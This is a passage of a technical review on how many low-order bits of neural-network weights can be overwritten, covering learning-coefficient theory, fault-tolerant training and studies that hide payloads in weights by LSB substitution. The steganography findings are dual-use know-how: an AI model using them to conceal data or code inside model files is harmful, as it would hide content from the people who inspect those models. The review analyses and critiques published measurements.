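| a²b², at the crossing | two crossing lines | ε^(1/2) × log(1/ε) | 1/2, with m = 2 |
| a²b⁴, at the crossing | two crossing lines | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

With d weights and positive curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. The sharpness of the minimum affects only the constant c. Each flat direction lowers λ by 1/2, and more complicated shapes can lower it further.

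### The link to description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a theorem that connects λ to the length of a message. A sender wants to transmit n data points and first describes a probability distribution that the model can represent, then the data encoded with it. The theorem states that a code of this kind exists whose excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, is

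λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The code assigns short codewords to distributions that many weight settings produce, and long ones to distributions that need precisely tuned weights. With n data points, it isn't useful to distinguish distributions whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weight settings within that tolerance shrinks like (1/n)^λ, and the codeword's length is minus the logarithm of this volume, or λ log n.

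For example, a model with 1,000 weights and no flat directions has λ = 500. With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is 10,000 bits, or 10 per weight. If redundancy lowers λ to 50, the leading term falls to 1,000 bits, or one per weight.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They avoid this problem in the first stage of training by treating each chunk of text as one data point, but the theory doesn't cover later fine-tuning. The theorem also shows only that a good code exists, and practical compression methods may perform much worse.

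To connect the theorem with quantization, they give a less formal argument. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing s divides the space into cells of volume s^d. If a cell may be no larger than the region of good settings, the number of bits per weight at a loss tolerance of ε comes to about

(λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

This compares only volumes, and a cell can have the right volume but the wrong shape. In the model y = abx with ε = 0.0001, the strip of good settings around (1, 1) is about 0.014 wide. Ignoring constant factors, the volume rule allows a square cell with sides of 0.1, but at one corner, (1.05, 1.05), the loss is about a hundred times the tolerance. Rounding or overwriting each weight separately can't use all the room in a diagonal strip, so the formula underestimates how many bits are needed.

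### Tests on the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. At each checkpoint they estimated λ and measured how far they could compress the model before the loss rose by 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around there, and other thresholds gave similar curves. This limit is generous, since a rise of 0.5 nats (the usual unit) lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40%.

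To quantize the network, they clipped each weight to a range and rounded it to evenly spaced levels, choosing the range that did the least damage. They then looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the loss within the limit. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Checkpoints with a higher λ needed more levels, as the theory predicts.

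The straight line doesn't confirm the formula. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rises in proportion to λ, but the fits use the number of levels. They also leave out some checkpoints that don't follow the line. At 90,000 steps, the quantization method failed for the models with 14 and 70 million weights. The fits were worse when the largest weight set the range.

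Both quantities also tend to rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against training steps gives similar curves. The correlation would be more convincing if it held across networks at the same stage of training.

Other kinds of damage gave looser results:

| Change to the weights | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Noise proportional to each weight | Checkpoints with a higher λ mostly tolerated less noise |
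| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern, probably because the weights change size during training |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Checkpoints with a higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the 6.9-billion model levelled off late in training |
| Deleting random attention heads (parts of an attention layer), then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

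Proportional noise is the closest match to overwriting the low-order bits of float weights, so its result is the most relevant here. It supports the idea that redundancy makes networks tolerate changes to their weights, though less clearly than the quantization result does.

### How well the coefficient can be estimated

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. The method of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps that combine random noise, the slope of the loss, and a pull back toward the start. It then computes

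estimated λ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where nβ sets how strongly the steps favour a low loss. If wandering around barely raises the loss, the estimate is low. Lau and colleagues checked the method on networks without nonlinear functions, for which mathematicians have worked out the true λ, and it was accurate for up to 100 million weights. No such check exists for language models.

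Urdshals and colleagues are cautious about their estimates and compare them only within one model and with the same settings. The mathematical guarantees for this kind of sampling don't hold for all neural networks. The estimate changes with β, although in theory it shouldn't, and the one value of β that theory recommends was too small to give stable results. The estimates for the Pythia models were also only in the hundreds. With a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for bits per weight turns an estimate of 300 for 6.9 billion weights into 0.00000004 bits per weight, which is absurd.

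Their settings also make the estimate depend on ordinary curvature. If the loss is quadratic and the sampling is perfect, a direction with curvature h adds ½ × h / (h + 10) to the estimate, where 10 is the strength of the pull (300) divided by nβ (30). A direction with a curvature of 1,000 adds nearly the full ½, but one with a curvature of 0.1 adds only 0.005. Below 10, the contribution is roughly proportional to the curvature, so a network with many shallow directions gets a low estimate even if none of them is completely flat. The Pythia results may therefore reflect low curvature as much as the singular geometry in the theorem.

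*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures a similar local volume from a few samples instead of a long sampling run. Its method can also measure how much the outputs change instead of how much the loss rises, which is closer to the harm overwriting could do.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling symmetry to object to the popular idea that flat minima perform better on new data. In the model y = abx, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the diagonal entries of the Hessian add up to 4 at the first and 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum as high as one likes, provided the Hessian isn't zero. Volume can't distinguish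 between minima, because the valley of equivalent settings never ends and every minimum therefore has an infinite volume of good settings around it. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by counting only settings within a fixed distance.

*Flatness is a False Friend* replies that rescaling also changes the slopes of the loss, so the same argument would count against training by gradient descent. This shows that the problem is general but doesn't solve it. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling single units can still change measures of this type. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) works out which of these rescalings affect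 its own measure.

More recent papers reconsider how to define flatness. *Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that curvature has no meaning until one chooses how to measure distance between weight settings, and attributes the sensitivity to rescaling to the habit of using ordinary distance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues for a distance based on Fisher information, which reflects how much the model's predictions change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) and *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treat all settings related by a symmetry as one point before measuring curvature.

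The right way to measure distance between weight settings when studying tolerance to bit changes depends on the number format. In a float format, it is the relative change in each weight. If a and b each have a relative error of typical size e, the expected loss in the model y = abx is about 2e² at every point on the curve, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At the second point, the larger curvature for b exactly offsets its smaller absolute error. Rescaling a weight by a power of two changes only its exponent, not its mantissa.

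In integer formats, the weights in a layer share one step size. Rescaling the whole layer rescales the step too, so the weights keep the same relative precision. But if one unit's incoming weights become ten times larger, the shared step may also become up to ten times larger, and every other weight in the layer then loses precision. The network computes the same function before rounding but tolerates fewer overwritten bits. The local learning coefficient can't reflect this loss, because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, as Lau and colleagues proved.

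## How training raises or lowers tolerance

A network with surplus weights can spread its computation across many units or concentrate most of it in a few, and both arrangements can have the same loss. Training affects which arrangement the network ends up with and the curvature of the loss around the final weights.

### Surplus weights without special training

Around 1990, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci noted in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* that people often cited fault tolerance as an inherent property of neural networks. They found that in CMAC networks, more generalisation between inputs reduced the harm from lost weights but increased the harm from weights stuck at an extreme value.

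Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, tested how pruning affects fault tolerance by training pairs of networks from identical starting weights. Each network had one input and one output, and learned the sine function from 50 evenly spaced points. One network in each pair trained normally for 30,000 passes through the data. They removed the least relevant unit from the other after every 500 passes. They then set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the error rose.

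In one pair, the normal network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62, but the normal network was no more tolerant. In both, deleting any one of several weights raised the root-mean-square error by at least 0.707, the error of a network that always outputs zero. Pruning had removed the small weights, and the remaining weights matched the normal network's important weights almost one to one. Segee and Carter suggest that the starting weights largely determine which units become important.

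The surplus weights do help if exactly one random weight fails, because that weight is only a third as likely to be important. But if each weight in either network has the same chance of failing, both networks lose the same number of important weights on average. Deleting a weight also changes it much more than overwriting its low-order bits. If the output error is roughly proportional to the weight error, overwriting 20 bits of a critical float32 weight would add an error of about 0.03, compared with 0.7 for deleting it. These networks could therefore have plenty of spare precision even though their surplus weights gave them little protection.

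Segee and Carter (1994) concluded in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* that two common classes of network are not inherently tolerant of losing units. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993) showed in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons* that standard training doesn't give the best robustness to lost units, and they modified the training algorithm to make networks more robust.

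Suppose one hidden unit contributes v to an output. Replacing it with R identical units, each with an outgoing weight 1/R as large, leaves the function and the loss unchanged. Losing one unit then reduces the output by v/R instead of v, but training on the loss alone doesn't favor this arrangement. Adding the common penalty on the sum of squared weights doesn't change this for ReLU units, because the single unit and the R copies have the same total penalty once each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to minimize it.

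In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995), Phatak and Koren added tolerance by replicating hidden units. They showed that fewer than three copies can't protect against every possible single fault, and that most problems need many more. For example, if a unit outputs +1 or −1 and one of its two copies sticks at the wrong value, their contributions cancel. With three copies, the two working ones outweigh the faulty one.

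In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested pruning on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They used adversarial training, which includes images altered slightly to cause mistakes so that the network learns to resist them. After pruning the smallest weights and retraining, they set random weights to zero. The table gives average accuracy on unaltered images over five runs, with 40% of the remaining weights set to zero.

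| Weights pruned | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 31 points |
| 20% | 81% | 14 points |
| 40% | 94% | 1 point |
| 60% | 89% | 7 points |
| 80% | 72% | 17 points |

The runs vary too much to show that moderate pruning helps, but they show no sign that removing surplus weights hurts. When 80% of the remaining weights failed, every version performed close to chance.

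Adversarial training seemed to lower tolerance. Networks trained this way began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than naturally trained ones, and the gap became clear beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that adversarial training makes the boundaries between classes more fragile when weights change. But adversarial training also added five passes through the data to the original ten, so longer training could explain some of the difference.

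### Training with noise

Adding noise to the weights during training can encourage a network to spread its computation across many weights. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards expanded the loss to find the penalties that this noise adds. They predicted better fault tolerance and performance on new examples, and simulations on two classification problems supported both predictions.

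Training that adds a fresh random error to each weight at every step approximately minimises the loss plus the expected damage from those errors. If the typical size of each error is proportional to the size of its weight, the earlier curvature formula implies that training penalises the same sum of saliencies that predicts the damage from overwriting low-order bits in float weights.

This penalty also favours spreading a computation across several units. In the single-unit example, relative errors of size e in the outgoing weights give an output error of e × v with one unit, but only e × v / √R with R copies, so the arrangement with copies now has a lower training loss.

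Training with noise of a fixed size is less useful for float formats. Training can make the noise smaller relative to the weights by making the weights larger. Larger weights don't help against overwriting, because the errors in float weights grow along with the weights.

Engineers can also use bit-error injection, which flips random stored bits at a chosen rate during training so that the loss includes the damage from the faults they expect. The curvature formula doesn't hold for changes as large as high-order bit flips, but training can still adjust the weights to reduce the damage from them. The method works better with integer formats than with float formats, where one flipped exponent bit can dominate the loss for a whole training step.

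In a doctoral dissertation, Segee trained networks with random intermittent faults and found that this significantly improved their fault tolerance. In one type of network, deleting any single weight after training either left the error unchanged or reduced it. The reductions suggest that training with faults may not produce the best intact network, because it minimises the error averaged over faults.

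In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro made the hidden units noisy instead of the weights. Networks trained this way developed redundant patterns of activity from which later layers could recover the right answer despite errors. A compact pattern uses a small hidden layer fully but works only if every unit is reliable.

### Penalising sensitive weights

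Instead of sampling errors, training can penalise sensitivity directly. Hessian-aware training adds a measure of curvature to the loss, which favours flatter minima. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, a paper from October 2026, target the most sensitive weights instead. For 8-bit integer weights with step s, they estimate the damage from flipping the top bit as

|slope of the loss for the weight| × 128 s

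In an image classifier called ResNet-18, 1% of the weights accounted for 19.5% of the total estimated damage.

LEAN reduces both factors by adding two penalties during training. One discourages unusually large weights, which allows a smaller step s for the whole layer. The other reduces the slopes for the most sensitive 1% of weights. Training with these penalties takes ten passes through the data and about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning of the same length. Across nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, it reduced the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of 5 to 13 and changed accuracy by no more than 0.5 percentage points. In three small language models, it reduced the number by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3.

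In a comparison by Rahaman and Bhunia, 1.01% of weights were highly sensitive after Hessian-aware training, against 1.00% after normal training. This measure favours LEAN, a training method that optimises it directly, but they also attacked the networks with the bit flips chosen to do the most damage. They assumed that an error-correcting code protected the most sensitive 1% of weights in each network. The normal and Hessian-aware networks fell to chance accuracy within 300 flips, while the LEAN network survived 300 flips in all three training runs and 500 in two of them. These results depend on the code correcting every flip in a protected bit, which they assumed without simulating the code.

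Most of the increase in tolerance came from the penalty on large weights. The penalty should also help networks tolerate overwritten low-order bits, but only in integer formats, where halving the step s allows one more overwritten bit per weight.

### Longer pre-training

Training can also lower tolerance while it improves the network. Developers pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it for particular uses. A common rule for a fixed computing budget is to pre-train on about 20 tokens per weight. Many developers use far more to get a better small model. Llama-3-8B's pre-training used 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

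Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The 30-million-weight model they discuss most received about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. They then added random noise to the trained weights, scaled to the spread of the initial weights, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

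Noise of the same size raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens. A fixed increase in loss raises perplexity by less in a better model, so the damage measured in loss must have grown even faster. More training always lowered perplexity when no noise was added, but with noise, perplexity fell and then rose as the number of training tokens increased. With larger noise, it began to rise after fewer tokens.

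Fine-tuning had a similar effect. After being trained to follow instructions, the language model OLMo-1B did up to 3% worse on one benchmark if it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model did not get worse in this way with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

Springer and colleagues explain the effect of noise with a network of two layers and no nonlinear functions. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but the new weights also give the noise another way to affect the output. With d inputs and noise of standard deviation γ in every weight, this adds 2dγ²σ. The error after noise therefore changes by

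2dγ²σ − σ²

Learning a feature reduces the error after noise only if the feature's strength, σ, is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then reduces the error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 increases it by 0.06. The network learns weaker features later in training, so it eventually learns features below the threshold, which increase the error after noise.

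Overwriting the low-order bits of float weights has a milder effect in this model, because the errors are proportional to the weights. If each hidden unit carries one feature, learning a new feature increases the damage from relative errors of size e by about 2e²σ². With 20 float32 bits overwritten, this extra damage is 0.3% of the improvement from learning the feature. Longer training still makes the network more sensitive in absolute terms, but the improvement outweighs the extra damage unless the errors are more than half as large as the weights.

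### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter more than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay moves language models into sharper regions of the loss.

In simple gradient descent, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h. If h is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore keeps training out of regions where the curvature is above 200, and a rate of 0.001 raises that limit to 2,000. Language models use more complicated training methods, so the limit is only a guide for them.

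Rofin and colleagues measured how much random noise in the weights changed the predictions of five language models at different points in pre-training. The effect grew during training. In two models trained for a long time at a constant learning rate, it stayed flat during that period and then rose sharply when the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the falling rate caused the rise.

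Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found the same pattern in the damage from quantization. They rounded the weights of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, at many points in its training. After an early rise, the relative increase in loss from rounding stayed roughly constant through about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell.

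In controlled experiments, they also trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate after different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion. Rounding did similar damage to all the resulting models. This challenges two studies from 2024, by Kumar and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, which concluded that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data.

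Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their controlled runs, so a difference in final rates can't explain their result. But they used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over most of training, so longer runs also spend more steps at low rates. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that damage from rounding grew with the number of training tokens under this schedule. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

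The learning rate schedule therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but training on more tokens could still have its own effect. The 160-million-parameter model was trained on at most 625 tokens per weight, far fewer than Springer and colleagues' most heavily trained models. SmolLM3 was trained on more than 3,000, but its long period at a constant learning rate only shows what happens before the rate falls.

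Curvature measurements support the idea that the learning-rate schedule affects tolerance. In the 160-million-parameter model, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries stayed fairly stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the rate fell. A fourfold rise in this sum reduces the number of low-order bits that can be overwritten in each weight by about one. A sharp rise in curvature may therefore use up only a few of the many spare bits in a float32 weight, but it matters much more in a model with 3-bit weights.

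Developers can avoid some of this loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher peak learning rates reduced the damage from rounding, sometimes without raising the loss before rounding. Averaging the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate also helped. The averaged model was worse at full precision than the models whose learning rate decayed at the end of training, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits.

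### Changes made before training ends

In all the noise and rounding tests above, the weights stay fixed after the error. If training continues instead, later steps can amplify even a tiny change, because slightly different weights have slightly different slopes, which change the next step and then the slopes after it.

Liu, Xie and colleagues measured this in a language model with 76.8 million weights (*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, November 2026). They copied the model partway through training, changed the weights of one copy by about 10^−5, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. If 10^−5 is relative to the size of the weights, the change is about as large as the one caused by overwriting the lowest 8 bits in float32.

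After a change at step 2,000 and 200 more training steps, the two copies had nearly the same loss but differed on the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions and on the answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Only 0.8% of their generated texts were identical. On one benchmark, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. A change of the same size at step 4,000 altered none of those 200 answers.

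The size of the effect depends on the model as well as the timing. Two other training runs of the small model also had sensitive and stable periods, at different steps, but one reacted much less strongly than the others. In OLMo-1B, only about 2.3% of top predictions differed after 200 steps. Changing the optimiser's record of past slopes, rather than the weights, had similar effects. Liu and colleagues reduced disagreement in the small model to 0.83% by damping the divergence, but this raised the loss by 0.11 nats.

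*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that changing a single weight very early in training can lead the network to a different minimum, separated by a region of higher loss from the one it would otherwise have reached. Networks became much less sensitive to such changes as training went on, although more pre-training made some language models less stable during later fine-tuning. Overwriting bits in a model and then training it further can therefore produce a model that is just as accurate but gives different answers, even if the overwriting alone would have changed almost none of them.

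## How many low-order bits can be overwritten

Since 2017, at least seven studies have overwritten the low-order bits of trained models' weights and measured when accuracy begins to fall. Nearly all the tests used float32 weights, which have 23 mantissa bits, and most found that 18 to 22 bits per weight could be overwritten before that point. A few reported figures are well outside that range, as low as 14 bits or as high as 27, and need a closer look.

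### The first measurements

Song and colleagues tested LSB substitution on eight models. They compressed and encrypted part of each model's training data, which made the data look random, and wrote the result into the lowest bits of every weight. They reported the largest number of bits they could use before accuracy dropped significantly, but didn't specify how large a drop counted as significant.

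| Task | Model | Weights | Bits overwritten | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 34-layer network | 460,000 | 18 | −0.14 |
| Faces, 530 people | 34-layer network | 500,000 | 18 | −0.13 |
| Faces, gender | 34-layer network | 460,000 | 20 | −0.11 |
| Faces, gender (other photographs) | 5-layer network | 880,000 | 22 | −0.14 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Two linear models | 2.6 million | 22 | +0.02 and −0.11 |
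| Film reviews, good or bad | Two linear models | 300,000 | 22 | −0.01 and −0.17 |

Among the image networks, those with only two classes tolerated more overwritten bits. Classification margins could explain this, because with more classes, another score is more likely to come close to the highest one. The row of results for the 5-layer network is inconsistent, since the paper's total of 17.6 million hidden bits works out to 20 bits per weight, not 22.

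*StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many bits per weight can be replaced without losing accuracy in four larger networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The estimates were 21 bits for AlexNet, 20 for GoogLeNet, 19 for VGG-16 and 16 for ResNet-50. Multiplying by the number of weights gives a capacity of 16 MB for GoogLeNet and 312 MB for VGG-16.

Their own tests don't support the figure for GoogLeNet. A 7.08 MB payload lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 58.1%, and a 12.75 MB payload lowered it to 55.3%. GoogLeNet has 7 million weights, so spreading 7.08 MB evenly would overwrite only about 8 bits of each and change a weight by at most 0.003%. Overwriting 20 bits per weight instead would use about 40% of the weights, and should do less harm than overwriting 20 bits in all of them. At least part of the payload must therefore have gone into higher bits than the capacity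 figure assumes.

ResNet-18 has the same problem. It lost 9 points with the 12.75 MB payload, or about 9 bits per weight. In the five uncompressed networks for which the paper gives results, payloads of up to 17% of the file size did no clear harm, but those above 25% did. If 20 of every 32 bits were spare, the networks would tolerate payloads of up to 62%. The largest payload that GoogLeNet was shown to tolerate was 3.35 MB.

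### Tests with a fixed limit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) plotted accuracy against the number of overwritten bits in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*. They trained three networks to sort malware into ten families and filled the low bits with data from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A small fully connected network tolerated 21 overwritten bits per weight, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) 22, and a transformer with 176 million weights 24. They overstated the total capacities eightfold by counting bits as bytes. The transformer's capacity, for example, is about 530 MB, not 3.92 GB.

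Agrawal and colleagues tested ten models on the same malware and stopped counting spare bits when accuracy had dropped by 1%. Under this rule, the fully connected network from the earlier paper has 19 spare bits. Zhang and colleagues had counted 21, continuing until its accuracy fell from 84.2% to below 80%. Differences of one or two bits between studies may therefore come from the choice of accuracy limit alone.

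| Model | Weights overwritten | Spare bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,560 | 22 |
| Support vector machine | 26,703 | 27 |
| Fully connected network | 34,148 | 19 |
| Xception, newly trained layers | 34,176 | 20 |
| Discriminator of an image-generating network | 118,026 | 20 |
| DenseNet121, newly trained layers | 700,106 | 20 |
| Recurrent network | 1.1 million | 24 |
| Convolutional network | 1.5 million | 20 |
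| VGG16, all layers | 14.7 million | 20 |
| InceptionV3, newly trained layers | 2.1 million | 25 |
| InceptionV3, pre-trained layers | 21.8 million | 14 |

*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, by Mei and Stamp, applies the same 1% limit to nine ImageNet classifiers. They set the low bits to zero, which does slightly more damage than overwriting them with random data. Within the limit, they could zero 18 to 20 bits per weight in eight of the networks and 24 in AlexNet.

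The most recent test, in *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), used four transformers with 86 to 125 million weights each. Two judge whether a text is positive or negative, and two classify small photographs. The researchers wrote payloads into the lowest 4 to 23 bits of the weights, and performance fell by at most 0.78%. The payloads were too small to show that the whole mantissa is expendable. Even the larger one, at 9 MB, fills the lowest 23 bits of only about 3 million weights, or at most 4% of a network.

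Their method for erasing hidden data is a better test, because it replaces the lowest 19 bits in all the main weight matrices. On average, this changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. They evaluated each network on only 512 examples, so each example accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, but a serious loss would still have been visible.

### Overwriting more than 23 bits

The 24th bit from the bottom of a float32 weight is the lowest exponent bit. With the lowest 24 bits overwritten, a weight of 0.15625 can end up anywhere from 0.125 to 0.5. With 25 bits overwritten, a weight keeps only its sign and a very rough size, so 0.15625 can end up anywhere from 0.125 to 2, and 0.05 anywhere from 0.008 to 0.125.

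A layer near the output could plausibly work with such weights, because its errors pass through few later layers. The 25 bits for InceptionV3 apply to two new layers at the top of the network. When Zhang and colleagues overwrote only the output layer, the fully connected network tolerated 25 overwritten bits and the transformer tolerated 26.

The figure of 24 bits for the whole of AlexNet is harder to believe. Setting that many bits to zero limits all 60 million weights to the sizes 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. Mei and Stamp report no loss of accuracy, but they give AlexNet's original accuracy as 60.6% in one place and 51.1% in another. *StegoNet* estimated 21 bits for the same network.

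The highest figure, 27 bits, belongs to the support vector machine of Agrawal and colleagues. Its coefficients were probably 32-bit numbers, which would mean the overwriting reached four exponent bits. Scikit-learn, the software library they used, normally stores such a model's coefficients in 64 bits, but the lowest 28 bits of a 64-bit number are all unimportant mantissa bits, so accuracy would not have fallen where it did. The tests also went up to 32 bits, which fits 32-bit coefficients.

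The number of coefficients may help explain why the model tolerated this. A linear model that compares ten classes in pairs, using 256 inputs, needs 45 × 256 = 11,520 weights, but the paper counts 26,703. That equals 9 × 2,967, which is consistent with storing the same model as 2,967 training examples, called support vectors, with nine coefficients for each. To classify a file, a model stored this way compares it with every support vector and adds up the results, weighted by the coefficients.

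These coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Overwriting 27 bits preserves each one's sign, but a coefficient larger than 0.00003 in size can end up anywhere between 0.00003 and 2 in size. If the new bits are random, about one coefficient in eight ends up above 0.5 in size. The model then relies mainly on a random eighth of its support vectors, with the correct signs, and a few hundred examples may well be enough to tell the classes apart. In that case, the model would tolerate the overwriting more because its examples are redundant than because its coefficients have spare precision.

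Ordinary weights in a support vector machine tolerate fewer overwritten bits. In the 215-weight model of Raghapur and Stamp, accuracy fell sharply once they had inverted about 23 to 25 low-order bits, recovered briefly at 26, and collapsed at 30. Accuracy can recover because inverting one more exponent bit can bring a weight back toward its original size. For example, a weight of 0.15625 becomes 1.75 when 25 bits are inverted but 0.11 when 26 are. With 30 bits inverted, a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 shrinks to less than 10^−37, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum.

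### The low figure for InceptionV3

Agrawal and colleagues kept the weights that InceptionV3 had learned from photographs and trained only the new top layers, on malware converted into images. When they overwrote the low-order bits of the pre-trained weights, accuracy dropped by about 1% at 15 bits per weight and steeply at 16, although overwriting 16 bits changes a typical weight by only 0.2%. Mei and Stamp found that the same architecture tolerated overwriting 20 bits when it classified photographs.

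Errors of 0.2% can do serious harm in a network this deep only if the layers amplify them, by something like 10% per layer. Trained layers tend to damp errors when the signal lies along the directions they stretch most. Malware files look nothing like the photographs that shaped those directions, which may weaken the damping. But DenseNet121 is deeper and classified the same files, and Agrawal and colleagues describe InceptionV3 as the only notable exception among their models, so the unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation. The figure of 14 bits may be specific to this one trained model.

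### Depth and the number of weights

The tiny logistic regression is the clearest evidence that spare precision doesn't depend on a large surplus of weights. It identifies 87% of the malware files correctly from how often each byte value occurs. It has 22 spare bits, two more than VGG16, which has 5,700 times as many weights. The linear text models of Song and colleagues also had 22 spare bits, but they had many more weights than training documents, so surplus weights could explain their tolerance.

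The results of Mei and Stamp show a clearer relation with depth:

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Spare bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 60.0 | 24 |
| VGG16 | 16 | 138.0 | 20 |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 11.7 | 19 |
| ResNet34 | 34 | 21.8 | 19 |
| InceptionV3 | 42 | 27.1 | 20 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 25.6 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 | 88.0 | 19 |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 44.5 | 18 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 8.0 | 18 |

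If the errors from different layers are independent and later layers pass them on unchanged, a 16-layer network has four times the error of a single-layer model, and so two fewer spare bits. A 100-layer network has ten times the error, and so 3.3 fewer spare bits. The logistic regression has 22 spare bits, so this estimate gives 20 for VGG16 and 18 or 19 for ResNet101, close to what Mei and Stamp measured. The agreement must be partly luck, since the tasks differ and real layers can damp or amplify errors, but the estimate accounts for most of the figures without using the number of weights.

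### Networks that are already compressed

Storing a network in 8 bits per weight removes most of its spare precision. Liu and colleagues wrote payloads into four small networks that they describe as compressed. The table compares the accuracy of these networks with GoogLeNet's. Random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Network | No payload | 0.36 MB | 0.59 MB | 1.88 MB |
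|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, for comparison | 69.8% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Compressed VGG-16 | 70.5% | 51.6% | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Compressed AlexNet | 57.0% | 31.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 57.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MobileNet | 70.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks can't keep their accuracy after even a slight change to their weights. Retraining the other weights around the payload prevented most of the damage from the smallest payload. But the collapse in accuracy seems too severe to come from changes to low-order bits alone. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights of 8 bits each, so a 0.36 MB payload is less than one bit per weight. Writing it into the lowest bits would move each weight by at most one of 256 steps. Filling all 8 bits of some weights instead would replace about 9% of the weights with arbitrary values, which could easily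 ruin a network.

SqueezeNet fits the explanation even less well. Its 1.24 million weights take up 4.6 MB, or about 30 bits each, which suggests that they are stored in 32 bits and that each has as much room for a payload as a GoogLeNet weight. The experiment shows that a payload can easily destroy a compact network, but it can't show how many low-order bits of an 8-bit weight can be overwritten without harming the network.

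### From float32 to bfloat16

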